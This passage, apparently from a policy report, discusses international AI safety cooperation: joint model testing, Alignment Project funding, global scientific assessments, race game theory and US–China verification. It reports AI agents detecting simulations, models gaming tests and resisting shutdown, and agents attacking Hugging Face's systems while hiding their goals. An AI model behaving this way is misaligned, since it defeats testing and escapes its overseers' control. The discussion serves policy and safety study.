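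The results about judging are more relevant to superintelligence. Two AI models marked the agents' work. One disagreed with the human markers on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%, usually because they were too lenient. Developers who use AI to supervise AI should expect the supervisors to miss things a person would catch. In English alone, agents also seemed to realise at least seven times that they were in a simulation, and some carried out the harmful task while advising against doing so in real life.

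### Who runs the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and the leaders' tools scored them. There is no documented case of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the members best placed to notice the errors had little control over the tools.

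A government is more likely to restrict a model because of another country's test if its own experts can repeat that test. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. They could not tell from the documents whether Kenya and Canada had wanted a larger role.

The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later one, but smaller groups have continued testing together. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a joint test by Singapore and South Korea on 12 routine office tasks, which they ran because they had noticed in the third exercise that agents mishandled sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. The American and British institutes had earlier tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024, according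 to NIST, and companies may find it easier to trust two governments than ten with an unreleased model.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute leads, comes closer to the Human Genome Project's way of funding research. It pays teams in several countries to work on alignment itself. It began in July 2025 with more than £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The other backers include the Canadian and Australian institutes, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several charities.

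Interest exceeded the available funding. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one application in 13. The successful teams work in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The 60 grants totalled £27 million, ranging from £50,000 to £1 million and averaging £450,000.

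Three of the projects show the range.

- LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Training also discourages the checker from pursuing goals of its own.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. One of their questions is whether controlling what a system remembers can influence how it behaves.
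- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. Developers today can't predict which of many possible solutions training will reach, including whether it will be an aligned one.

A method that made the outcome of training predictable would be valuable, but the Stanford team still has to show that its method works at a meaningful scale and that predicting the outcome helps anyone steer it. The grants are too recent for anyone to judge these ideas yet.

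Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, so his seat doesn't necessarily mean he influenced the decision. Such overlaps are hard to avoid when so few people are qualified to judge the work.

The Alignment Project's first round moved quickly for a government programme. Its timetable allowed about two months from the application deadline to a decision, although the public announcement came three months after that. In February the government promised a second round for the summer, but by August the project wrote on its website that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely and mentioned other academic grants instead. A mathematician deciding whether to spend the next five years on alignment would want to know whether funding will continue.

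### Counting researchers and money

The figure of about 600 full-time safety researchers comes from a 2025 count by Stephen McAleese, who listed the organisations doing technical work and estimated the staff at each. He counted about 500 more people in policy and other non-technical work. In 2022 he had counted about 300 technical researchers, so their number doubled in three years. This method can easily miss a professor who works on safety in an ordinary computer science department.

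Counting publications gives a much larger field. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found about 30,000 articles related to AI safety from 2017 to 2022, some 2% of all AI research. That is about 5,000 articles a year, more than 600 people could have written. Most of the difference arises because the publication count uses a broader definition, which includes work on making today's systems reliable or fair. A government that wants to expand "safety research" tenfold should therefore specify which definition it is using.

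Estimates of spending vary just as much with what they include.

| What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| US institute, fiscal 2026 | $10 million |
| Open Philanthropy's grants for technical alignment and oversight, 2024 | about $12 million |
| Alignment Project, first round in total | £27 million, about $36 million |
| UK institute, one year | almost $90 million |
| Employing 600 researchers at $150 an hour | $180 million |

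The Open Philanthropy figure is an estimate from Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, which calls Open Philanthropy the largest charitable funder of this work. The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. The last row is perhaps the best rough guide to the cost of the research itself, although it leaves out compute and understates company salaries. $180 million is about $1 for every $4,000 that four technology companies planned to invest in 2026, out of a total of $725 billion. If the true figure were ten times as high, it would be about $1 for every $400.

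### The British and American institutes

In a November 2026 article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, the researchers Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin put the American institute's yearly budget at $15 million and the British one's at almost $90 million. The British figure is plausible, since it equals about £66 million, the sum usually given for that institute. The American figure looks too high. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the institute received $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two previous years. That would make the British budget about nine times the American one, rather than six. Yet Lee and Hedlin point out that American developers released 59 notable AI models in 2025 and British developers released one.

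Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that in safety documents for their 2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American one with none. Funding explains only part of this difference. In April the White House removed the American institute's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job, and in June the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of models.

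In October the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. By then the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. American officials now use the term "super intelligence" loosely, as the name does. The move might involve the institute's experts more closely in decisions, but they would also be working closer to politicians.

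### What limits growth

The number of experienced supervisors is probably the tightest limit on the field's growth. Suppose a third of researchers can supervise, each supervisor takes on two newcomers at a time, and training lasts two years. The field would then grow from 600 researchers to 1,000 after two years and 6,000 after about nine. If each supervisor took on four newcomers, it would reach 6,000 in between five and six years, but training would probably be worse. These assumptions are invented, but nine years is close to the ten that the field would need to grow tenfold at its 2022–2025 rate.

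Hiring established scientists from other fields avoids some of the delay. Bergemann and Morris already know how to do research, but they need someone who knows alignment to tell them which of their ideas matter. The UK institute offers its grantees such an expert. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff, who are enough to advise 60 projects but would struggle to advise 600.

Companies draw away the same people with higher salaries. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress that the experts his government needs could easily earn more elsewhere. He wants to bring them in for limited "tours of duty". These experts know the latest methods, but they may be reluctant to offend the companies they expect to return to. At $150 an hour, employing about 33 people would use all of the American institute's $10 million and leave nothing for compute.

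Outside researchers also lack access to the models that matter most. Adan and colleagues studied five African projects that measured models' abilities, and none documented access to a company's unreleased models or to the inner workings of its private ones. The projects' findings came too late to affect a model's release. Academics studying whether advanced models hide their goals also lack this access, so they have to study older, downloadable models and hope that the advanced ones behave the same way. Work on cyberweapons or pathogens may also require a security clearance, which governments usually reserve for their own citizens. This excludes many of the foreign scientists an international programme is meant to attract.

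Compute is easier to buy. At its launch, the Alignment Project offered up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to DIGIT. Split evenly among 60 projects, that would be about £83,000 each, enough for many experiments on small models but not for training a model near the frontier.

With many teams, some will duplicate each other's work. In DNA sequencing, repeating a stretch that a centre had already read accurately would have been a waste. Duplication is less wasteful in alignment, where the worst result may be a method that everyone wrongly trusts. In the pilot test, the Singapore institute's error was found only because two other institutes had run the same problems.

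### What ten times the money could buy

A tenfold increase is under discussion in the United States. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would give the American institute $20 million a year, but he thinks it needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that sum in committee, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly how much the institute would need. The British institute already runs on almost as much, so the American one could presumably use $100 million within a few years if it could hire enough people.

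Research grants would be harder to expand at that rate. With ten times its £27 million, the Alignment Project could have funded 600 projects of the same average size, or three quarters of everyone who applied. About 500 of those projects would have come from applicants who did not make the shortlist. Funding the whole shortlist would have taken only about £45 million. A larger and more permanent fund would attract better applications, so these figures don't set an upper limit, but they suggest the budget should grow over several years rather than all at once. In the meantime, extra money could pay for longer grants, doctoral places, compute and repeat experiments, none of which requires hundreds of new experts in the first year.

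Sceptics object that most progress happens inside companies, where organised teams have the strongest models and a reason to finish. They expect a government that spreads money among universities to get many papers about small models. The argument for funding universities is that companies tend to improve the methods they already use, while an economist or a physicist may try something no company would pay for. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, made a similar argument when the company contributed to the Alignment Project, saying the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

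Funding more projects improves the odds of an important discovery if their ideas really are different. Sixty projects with an independent 2% chance each would have about a 70% chance of producing at least one such discovery, compared with 18% for ten projects. If every project rests on the same mistaken assumption, the chance is close to zero however many are funded. To benefit from breadth, a fund therefore has to choose projects with conflicting assumptions, including some that its reviewers think are wrong. It also has to get the promising ideas tested on a frontier model, which usually means asking a company.

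## A shared scientific assessment on the model of the climate panel

Scientists from many countries can also work together without running experiments, by reviewing published research and summarizing it for governments. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988. Chatham House mentions it among the institutions that might suit AI better than CERN. Three groups now produce similar assessments for AI. Yoshua Bengio has a leading role in all three, so they are less independent of one another than they look.

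### How the climate panel writes a report

The IPCC has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. The governments agree on an outline for each report and, along with observer organisations, nominate experts. A bureau of scientists elected by the governments then picks the authors, who work unpaid. Other experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. The authors must respond to every comment. For the 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors drew on more than 14,000 publications and received more than 78,000 comments.

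Government delegates then meet the authors and go through the summary for policymakers line by line. The delegates work by consensus, so one government can hold up a paragraph, but the authors can refuse wording that their chapters don't support. Governments accept the chapters as a whole and do not rewrite them.

This work gains the IPCC acceptance, because a government that has agreed to a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later in treaty talks. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and governments signed the UN climate convention two years later.

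The panel's last full cycle of reports ran from 2015 to 2023. Line-by-line approval by government delegates took little of that time, two weeks for the 2021 summary, but it can remove content. In one 2014 summary, governments cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The authors can also be cautious without pressure from governments. In 2007 they projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, leaving out a possible acceleration of ice flow because they thought the research was too limited. The 2013 report included an estimate of this acceleration and projected a rise of 26 to 82 centimetres.

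AI would advance too quickly for the IPCC's assessment timetable. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double 12 times during a seven-year assessment cycle, increasing by a factor of about 4,000.

### Three assessments of AI

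The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, originated at a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. The Singapore Consensus came out of a conference that Singapore organises, and Bengio sits on its 14-member steering committee.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | Singapore Consensus |
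|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly resolution of August 2025 | Singapore's invitation |
| Subject | Emerging risks of the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Priorities for technical safety research |
| People | More than 100 experts, over 30 of them writers | 40 members from 37 countries, serving three years | More than 100 participants from 13 countries in 2026 |
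| Role of governments | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints the members | Officials take part alongside academics and companies |
| Output | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, two updates in late 2025 | Preliminary report in July 2026, first brief in September 2026 | Editions in 2025 and July 2026 |

All three are much faster than the IPCC. The UN panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, helped pay for the work. The next annual report is meant to inform a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

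The Singapore organisers drew on the Safety Report and other lists of research priorities to write a first draft. They sent it to the steering committee and the participants, revised it several times in response to written comments and a two-day meeting in May, and published it in July. The result is meant to record where the participants broadly agreed.

The speed is possible partly because no government has to approve the wording. The Safety Report's national advisers give technical feedback, and the writers decide what to do with it. *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names Australia's adviser and states that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Nominating an adviser therefore commits a government to very little. Members of the UN panel serve as individuals and promise not to take instructions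 from any government.

The most important absentee is the United States, which is not among the 29 countries that Bengio and colleagues list as nominating advisers for 2026, though China is. Many researchers at American universities did contribute, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts. Staff of several American companies also took part in Singapore, as did the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists no contributors from the American institute. The UN panel has two American and two Chinese members, but their membership does not bind either government.

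Governments could add an IPCC-style session to approve a short summary, and a two-week delay would be tolerable. But requiring consensus would let the United States and China block sentences about their own companies. Those would often be the important sentences, because American institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025 and Chinese institutions produced 35, according to the UN panel.

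Agreement among the three documents is weaker evidence because their contributors overlap. Besides Bengio, two members of the UN panel are senior advisers to the Safety Report, and a lead writer of the Singapore document also wrote for the Safety Report. The UN report also cites the Safety Report. The overlap does let the groups divide the work. In 2026 the Safety Report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, and concentrated on risks from frontier AI.

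### What they conclude about loss of control

The February 2026 Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. They also found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed.

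The experts disagree about how likely such a loss of control is. According to the 2025 edition, quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*, some consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others think the likelihood is modest but the outcome so severe that it deserves attention. The senior advisers to the 2026 edition include both Geoffrey Hinton, who regards a 10% chance of extinction as a reasonable estimate, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology.

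The UN panel's September brief defines loss of control more broadly, as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, whether or not they could recover later. Someone who read the two documents in order might conclude that the danger had grown, even though part of the change was in the definition.

### How quickly the findings aged

An assessment can go out of date within months. In February 2026 the Safety Report described attackers using AI tools to assist in cyber operations. In April Anthropic published its results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger cyber abilities. By July *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reported that new models had raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Some developers could no longer rule out that their models would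 automate a cyberattack from start to finish.

The second finding was out of date within days. On 1 July the UN panel wrote that AI systems had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down "in laboratory settings". It did not claim that the problem was confined to laboratories, and it added that evidence of agents disobeying instructions was accumulating. Later that month, OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of a real company, Hugging Face.

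Interim updates are the usual way to keep an annual report current. The International AI Safety Report published its first update in October 2025, nine months after the first edition. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too fast for one report a year. A second update, on safeguards, followed in November. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, it found that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, although nobody knew how well the frameworks worked.

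The UN panel responded to the Hugging Face attack with a brief on 21 September, about ten weeks later. In July, it had named possible subjects for briefs, including the environment, child safety and financial markets, but not loss of control. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel's first explanation was neglect of basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do.

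The panel took ten weeks to release the brief, which is fast for a committee of 40, but the brief was unedited. OpenAI would also have had to contain its agents long before it came out. Briefs like this can inform the rules for the next system, but they can't replace monitoring of systems already running.

### What an assessment can change

An assessment can reduce existential risk only by changing what other people do, because it contributes no new alignment method. It might raise S, the chance of finding a solution in time, by directing researchers and funders towards neglected problems. It might raise A, the chance that developers adopt the solution, by giving governments a common set of facts from which to write rules. Those facts matter most for countries that cannot check companies' claims themselves. The UN panel says most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise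 to assess the most capable models, and 118 countries take no part in the main discussions about governing AI.

In February the 2026 Safety Report identified evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, as a growing obstacle to testing. The Singapore organisers used the report as a source for their draft, and in July the finished document listed tests that work on models with this ability among its priorities. It is much harder to show that any funder then spent money because of the finding. The Alignment Project had already chosen its 60 projects when the report appeared.

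The link to policy is also uncertain. According to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the panel presented its September brief in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to address the UN Security Council about AI. The brief may have influenced the questions he faced, but his invitation came before the brief.

A correct warning can also have little effect. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records a warning that Bengio gave at a summit in India in February 2026. He said the main new risk since the previous edition came from agents that work for long periods, have access to credentials and the internet, and interact with one another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face five months later closely matched this description. OpenAI had reviewed the Safety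 Report, so its staff could have known about the danger. In this case, an obligation to act on the warning would probably have helped more than further knowledge.

The UN panel could do more for research funding by saying where evidence is missing. Its July report has a section on such gaps, with examples that include labour markets, water use and the supply chain for chips. The examples do not include control of advanced agents, though the panel says elsewhere that reliable methods for it are lacking. A government looking for research to fund might therefore overlook this gap.

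### Too cautious or too alarming

Some critics complain that consensus documents understate extreme risks. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa told reporters that the panel had chosen to be cautious and included only findings with broad scientific consensus. This rule selects claims by how many experts accept them, regardless of how bad the outcome would be. Suppose a tenth of experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 50% and the rest put it at 1%. A panel that wanted broad agreement would probably report something close to the median of 1%, but a government that trusted all the experts equally should plan for the average, which is 5.9%.

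The panel's mandate also excludes military AI, so the panel cannot assess a race between armed forces to build superintelligence, even if its members take that possibility seriously.

The Safety Report does better on this point because it describes the disagreement without requiring the experts to settle it. But "some consider it likely" could mean two experts or half of them. The 2026 edition already uses forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to make its scenarios more specific. Later editions could also publish every contributor's probability of losing control, along with their reasons. These probabilities would still be opinions, but readers could see how they were distributed.

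The opposite charge is that the UN's name makes speculation look like established fact. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said when the report came out that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. That is true, but the same holds for many other technologies, and a reader may mistake the lack of a guarantee for evidence of danger. The panel is supposed to avoid prescribing policy, yet UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "Do not wait" when he launched its report.

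Newspapers can remove any remaining uncertainty in the panel's findings. In September, the panel suggested that AI safety "may be becoming" a question of collective security, and not only of how companies govern themselves. The Hindustan Times turned this into a statement that AI safety "must no longer be treated merely as a corporate governance issue". El Demócrata's *Controles actuales no bastan para frenar a los agentes de IA* (2026) was more careful and included the panel's caveat that the incident did not prove that people had lost control or that a severe loss was inevitable.

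The charges of exaggeration and understatement are both partly right, but they apply to different texts. The July report is restrained, and its section on agents lists loss of control as one of nine points, alongside payment protocols. The exaggeration comes mostly from the statements and headlines around the report. For existential risk, understatement seems the more serious fault. A government official can correct for an alarming headline by reading the report, but cannot learn from the report about a minority view it leaves out.

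## Joint research between the United States and China

American and Chinese institutions produce most of the world's notable AI models, so a safety method that both countries adopted would reach most of the important developers. Joint research could encourage adoption, because people are more likely to trust a method they helped develop. But each government sees the other's progress in AI as a threat, and a scientific panel cannot remove the reasons rivals have to cut corners on safety.

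### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of those reasons. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, or how good it is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ.
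- µ shows how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is small, a weak team can win by neglecting safety.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing, also from 0 to 1.

A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A safe success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to all. When the enmity e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. The predicted outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

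If two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, neither of which knows how capable anyone is, both start with a safety level of 0.8, either team can raise its chance of winning by about one percentage point by lowering its level by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8, so the team gains 0.008. It would have won half the time anyway, and its AI is now slightly more dangerous in those cases, so it loses 0.005. The team therefore benefits from cutting safety, and the other team reasons in the same way. They stop at 0.5, where the gain equals the loss and the chance of disaster is 50%. In general, teams this ignorant choose a safety level of s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that exceeds 1.

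The result changes if each team knows its own capability. In the example, each team then chooses a safety level of half its capability, so the weakest teams take the most risk. The more capable team always wins. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety level averages one third and the risk of disaster is 67%.

If every team's capability is public, the leader chooses the highest level of safety at which the second team would not gain by overtaking it. That level equals the leader's lead divided by e, so the leader takes the greatest risks when the race is close. With a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 when e is 1 and 0.6 when e is 0.5.

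The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| The same with e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| The same with five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 1, safety costs half as much speed | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less hostility always lowers the risk. Having more teams usually raises it, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. For example, with e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two.

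Teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capability. If each team knows its own, sharing that information can either lower or raise the risk. In the second row of the table, publishing every team's capability lowers the risk from 56% to 42%, but in the last row, where the teams are more hostile, it raises the risk from 33% to 42%.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams into joint projects. Joint safety research could also reduce the speed a team gives up for each unit of safety. The last row of the table shows the risk if research halves that loss, which has the same effect as doubling µ. The risk falls sharply even though the teams hate each other as much as before. Two rivals could also share a safety method that slows development less without revealing how close either is to superintelligence,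 and so avoid most of the danger that comes from knowing each other's progress.

### Whether restraint is rational

Both teams would do better if they could make a binding promise to be completely safe. In the original example, where neither knows who is ahead, two completely safe teams would each have an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. At the equilibrium each gets only 0.25, because half of the wins end in disaster. But if one team keeps the promise while the other secretly lowers its safety to about 0.82, the cheat gets 0.54 and the honest team gets 0.33. Each team is therefore tempted to cheat and has reason to fear that the other will.

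Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) first models the United States and China in a single-round version. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Competition gets worse when he adds the prospect of "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes. He finds that conditions for cooperation could appear when the model includes existential and other risks that accumulate.

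In November 2026, Martin and Kelly concluded in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. The next day, they added in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and audit.

The most important difference in assumptions between this conclusion and the race model is probably whether anyone can check restraint. The teams in the model choose their safety levels separately and have no way to enforce a promise. Armstrong and colleagues say that coordination might let the teams agree on something better than the equilibrium. Wagman (2026) says in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She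 thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, disagrees. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying of China, "we don't have trust and we can't verify". If he is right, a promise of restraint would be worth little at present. But that is a reason to study verification, because research may remove this obstacle.

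How much each side minds losing also matters. In the example where neither team knows who is ahead, complete safety is rational even without an agreement once e falls to 0.5. Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" implies an e close to 1. A government that considered its rival's safe superintelligence unpleasant but survivable would have a much lower e. The race model also gives the whole prize to whoever finishes first, and the case for restraint is stronger if a lead would bring only a temporary advantage.

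The race model also leaves out the possibility that governments may misjudge who is ahead, as the Allies did with the German bomb. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often inaccurate. They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, in which case American policy meant to win a race could start one.

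### Cold War precedents

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. In 1974 they signed a treaty that limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but for years they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country exploded a device at its own test site, one in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan, while scientists from the other country measured it there. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the work helped arms control progress. The treaty came into force in 1990.

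The experiment let each side see the other's measurements of an explosion that both knew about. In an AI version, each country might train a small model while the other's engineers tried to estimate how much compute it was using. If the estimates were accurate, both governments would have a method they had tested themselves. However, measuring a declared training run would not show that anyone could find a secret one. An explosion happens in one place and shakes the ground for thousands of kilometres, while a developer could spread a training run over several data centres.

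The second precedent was simpler and required no treaty or shared laboratory. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries clearly benefited from preventing an accident, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets.

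An AI developer could similarly publish a way to stop a system from copying or improving itself without human approval. Publishing it would raise A, the chance that builders adopt a solution. But unlike a lock, which did not make a Soviet bomb more powerful, a method that makes AI obey its users may also make it more useful to an army. Modern safety methods may also be much harder to explain without describing the system they protect.

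Rivals have also cooperated to reduce uncertainty. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed planes over one another's territory. The country being observed could inspect the plane beforehand or supply one of its own, and the treaty limited the resolution of the sensors. Each side therefore knew in advance what the other could see, which makes the treaty a useful model for inspecting data centres that hold secrets.

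### Which research rivals can safely share

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of joint research on AI safety:

1. It could advance AI capabilities worldwide.
2. It could help a rival catch up or pull ahead.
3. It could expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid that researchers study to estimate the damage from an AI cyberattack.
4. It could give a partner opportunities to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret means of access) in shared software or by misusing shared computers.

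They rate these risks for four areas of research.

| | Capabilities worldwide | Help to a rival | Sensitive information | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

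Verification means checking a claim, such as how much compute a developer used or whether it trained a model on a particular dataset, rather than investigating what a system can do. The parties can restrict the check to properties they all know about, so it should teach a rival little about building better AI. Checking hardware is riskier, since an inspector counting chips may also see how the building is protected. Some proposed verification devices would work without detailed knowledge of the chips. A partner might also build a backdoor into a verification tool so that it can fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find faults in it.

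Protocols are agreed procedures, such as how to report an accident, protect a model's weights or decide when a model is too dangerous to release. They consist mostly of what everyone already knows, and drafting them doesn't require access to a rival's systems. The main danger is political, because governments and companies have long used international standards to favour their own industries. Bucknall and colleagues give examples involving Chinese telecommunications standards, though they consider such abuse the exception.

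Shared infrastructure for safety research includes computers and software. A jointly owned computing cluster could run large experiments that neither country's universities can afford, but the same chips could train a dangerous model. Sharing the cluster offers some protection, because each partner could more easily notice what the other was doing. Ordinary testing software is much less sensitive. The international network of safety institutes, for example, has already used British and Singaporean tools in its joint tests.

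Evaluations are a difficult subject for joint research because the techniques testers use to bring out a model's full abilities can also be used to improve the model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and developers now build that instruction into some models. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks also requires secret knowledge. The two countries could more easily work together on tests for bias or false statements, but these would do little to reduce the risk from superintelligence.

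Verification and protocols are the most suitable of the four areas for joint research because the partners can limit the work to knowledge they already share or claims they have agreed to check. This limit also reduces what the research can achieve. A protocol that codifies existing methods does not provide the methods that are still missing, and a verification tool can show that a developer kept a promise but not that the promise was enough to make its AI safe. Research in both areas should mainly raise A. The search for alignment methods, which would raise S, is not one of the four areas.

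Bucknall and colleagues assessed only the risks and left the benefits for later research, so a low risk rating is not a recommendation to fund the work. The ratings are also judgements by researchers at Western institutions. A Chinese official might worry much more than they do about foreign inspectors in a data centre, and an American official might object to any arrangement that taught Chinese engineers about advanced chips.

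### Cooperation among scientists

Scientists in the two countries already work together more than their governments do. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner in 2017 and stayed ahead through 2022, the last year with complete data. Even so, a large majority of American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

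These figures show that the researchers know one another, but not that the papers deal with superintelligence. Scientific cooperation can also greatly advance AI capabilities. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing invented deep residual networks, a design that helped AI developers everywhere by making it practical to train much deeper neural networks.

Track-II dialogues are unofficial meetings where experts can discuss ideas without committing their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Western and Chinese scientists, who issue joint statements. At their 2024 meeting in Venice, they named verification as a possible area for cooperation. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have also run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*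 (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits this dialogue with helping to prepare the first talks between the two governments. This year the dialogue also led to a Brookings report on a common understanding of the dangers from terrorists and other non-state groups.

Participants in such meetings can agree that a test or a safeguard would be useful, but they cannot give one another access to a company's latest model or exempt a project from export controls.

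### What the governments have agreed

The American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at a meeting in 2023. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI and planned more meetings. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment concerned how governments would use AI and did not require any research.

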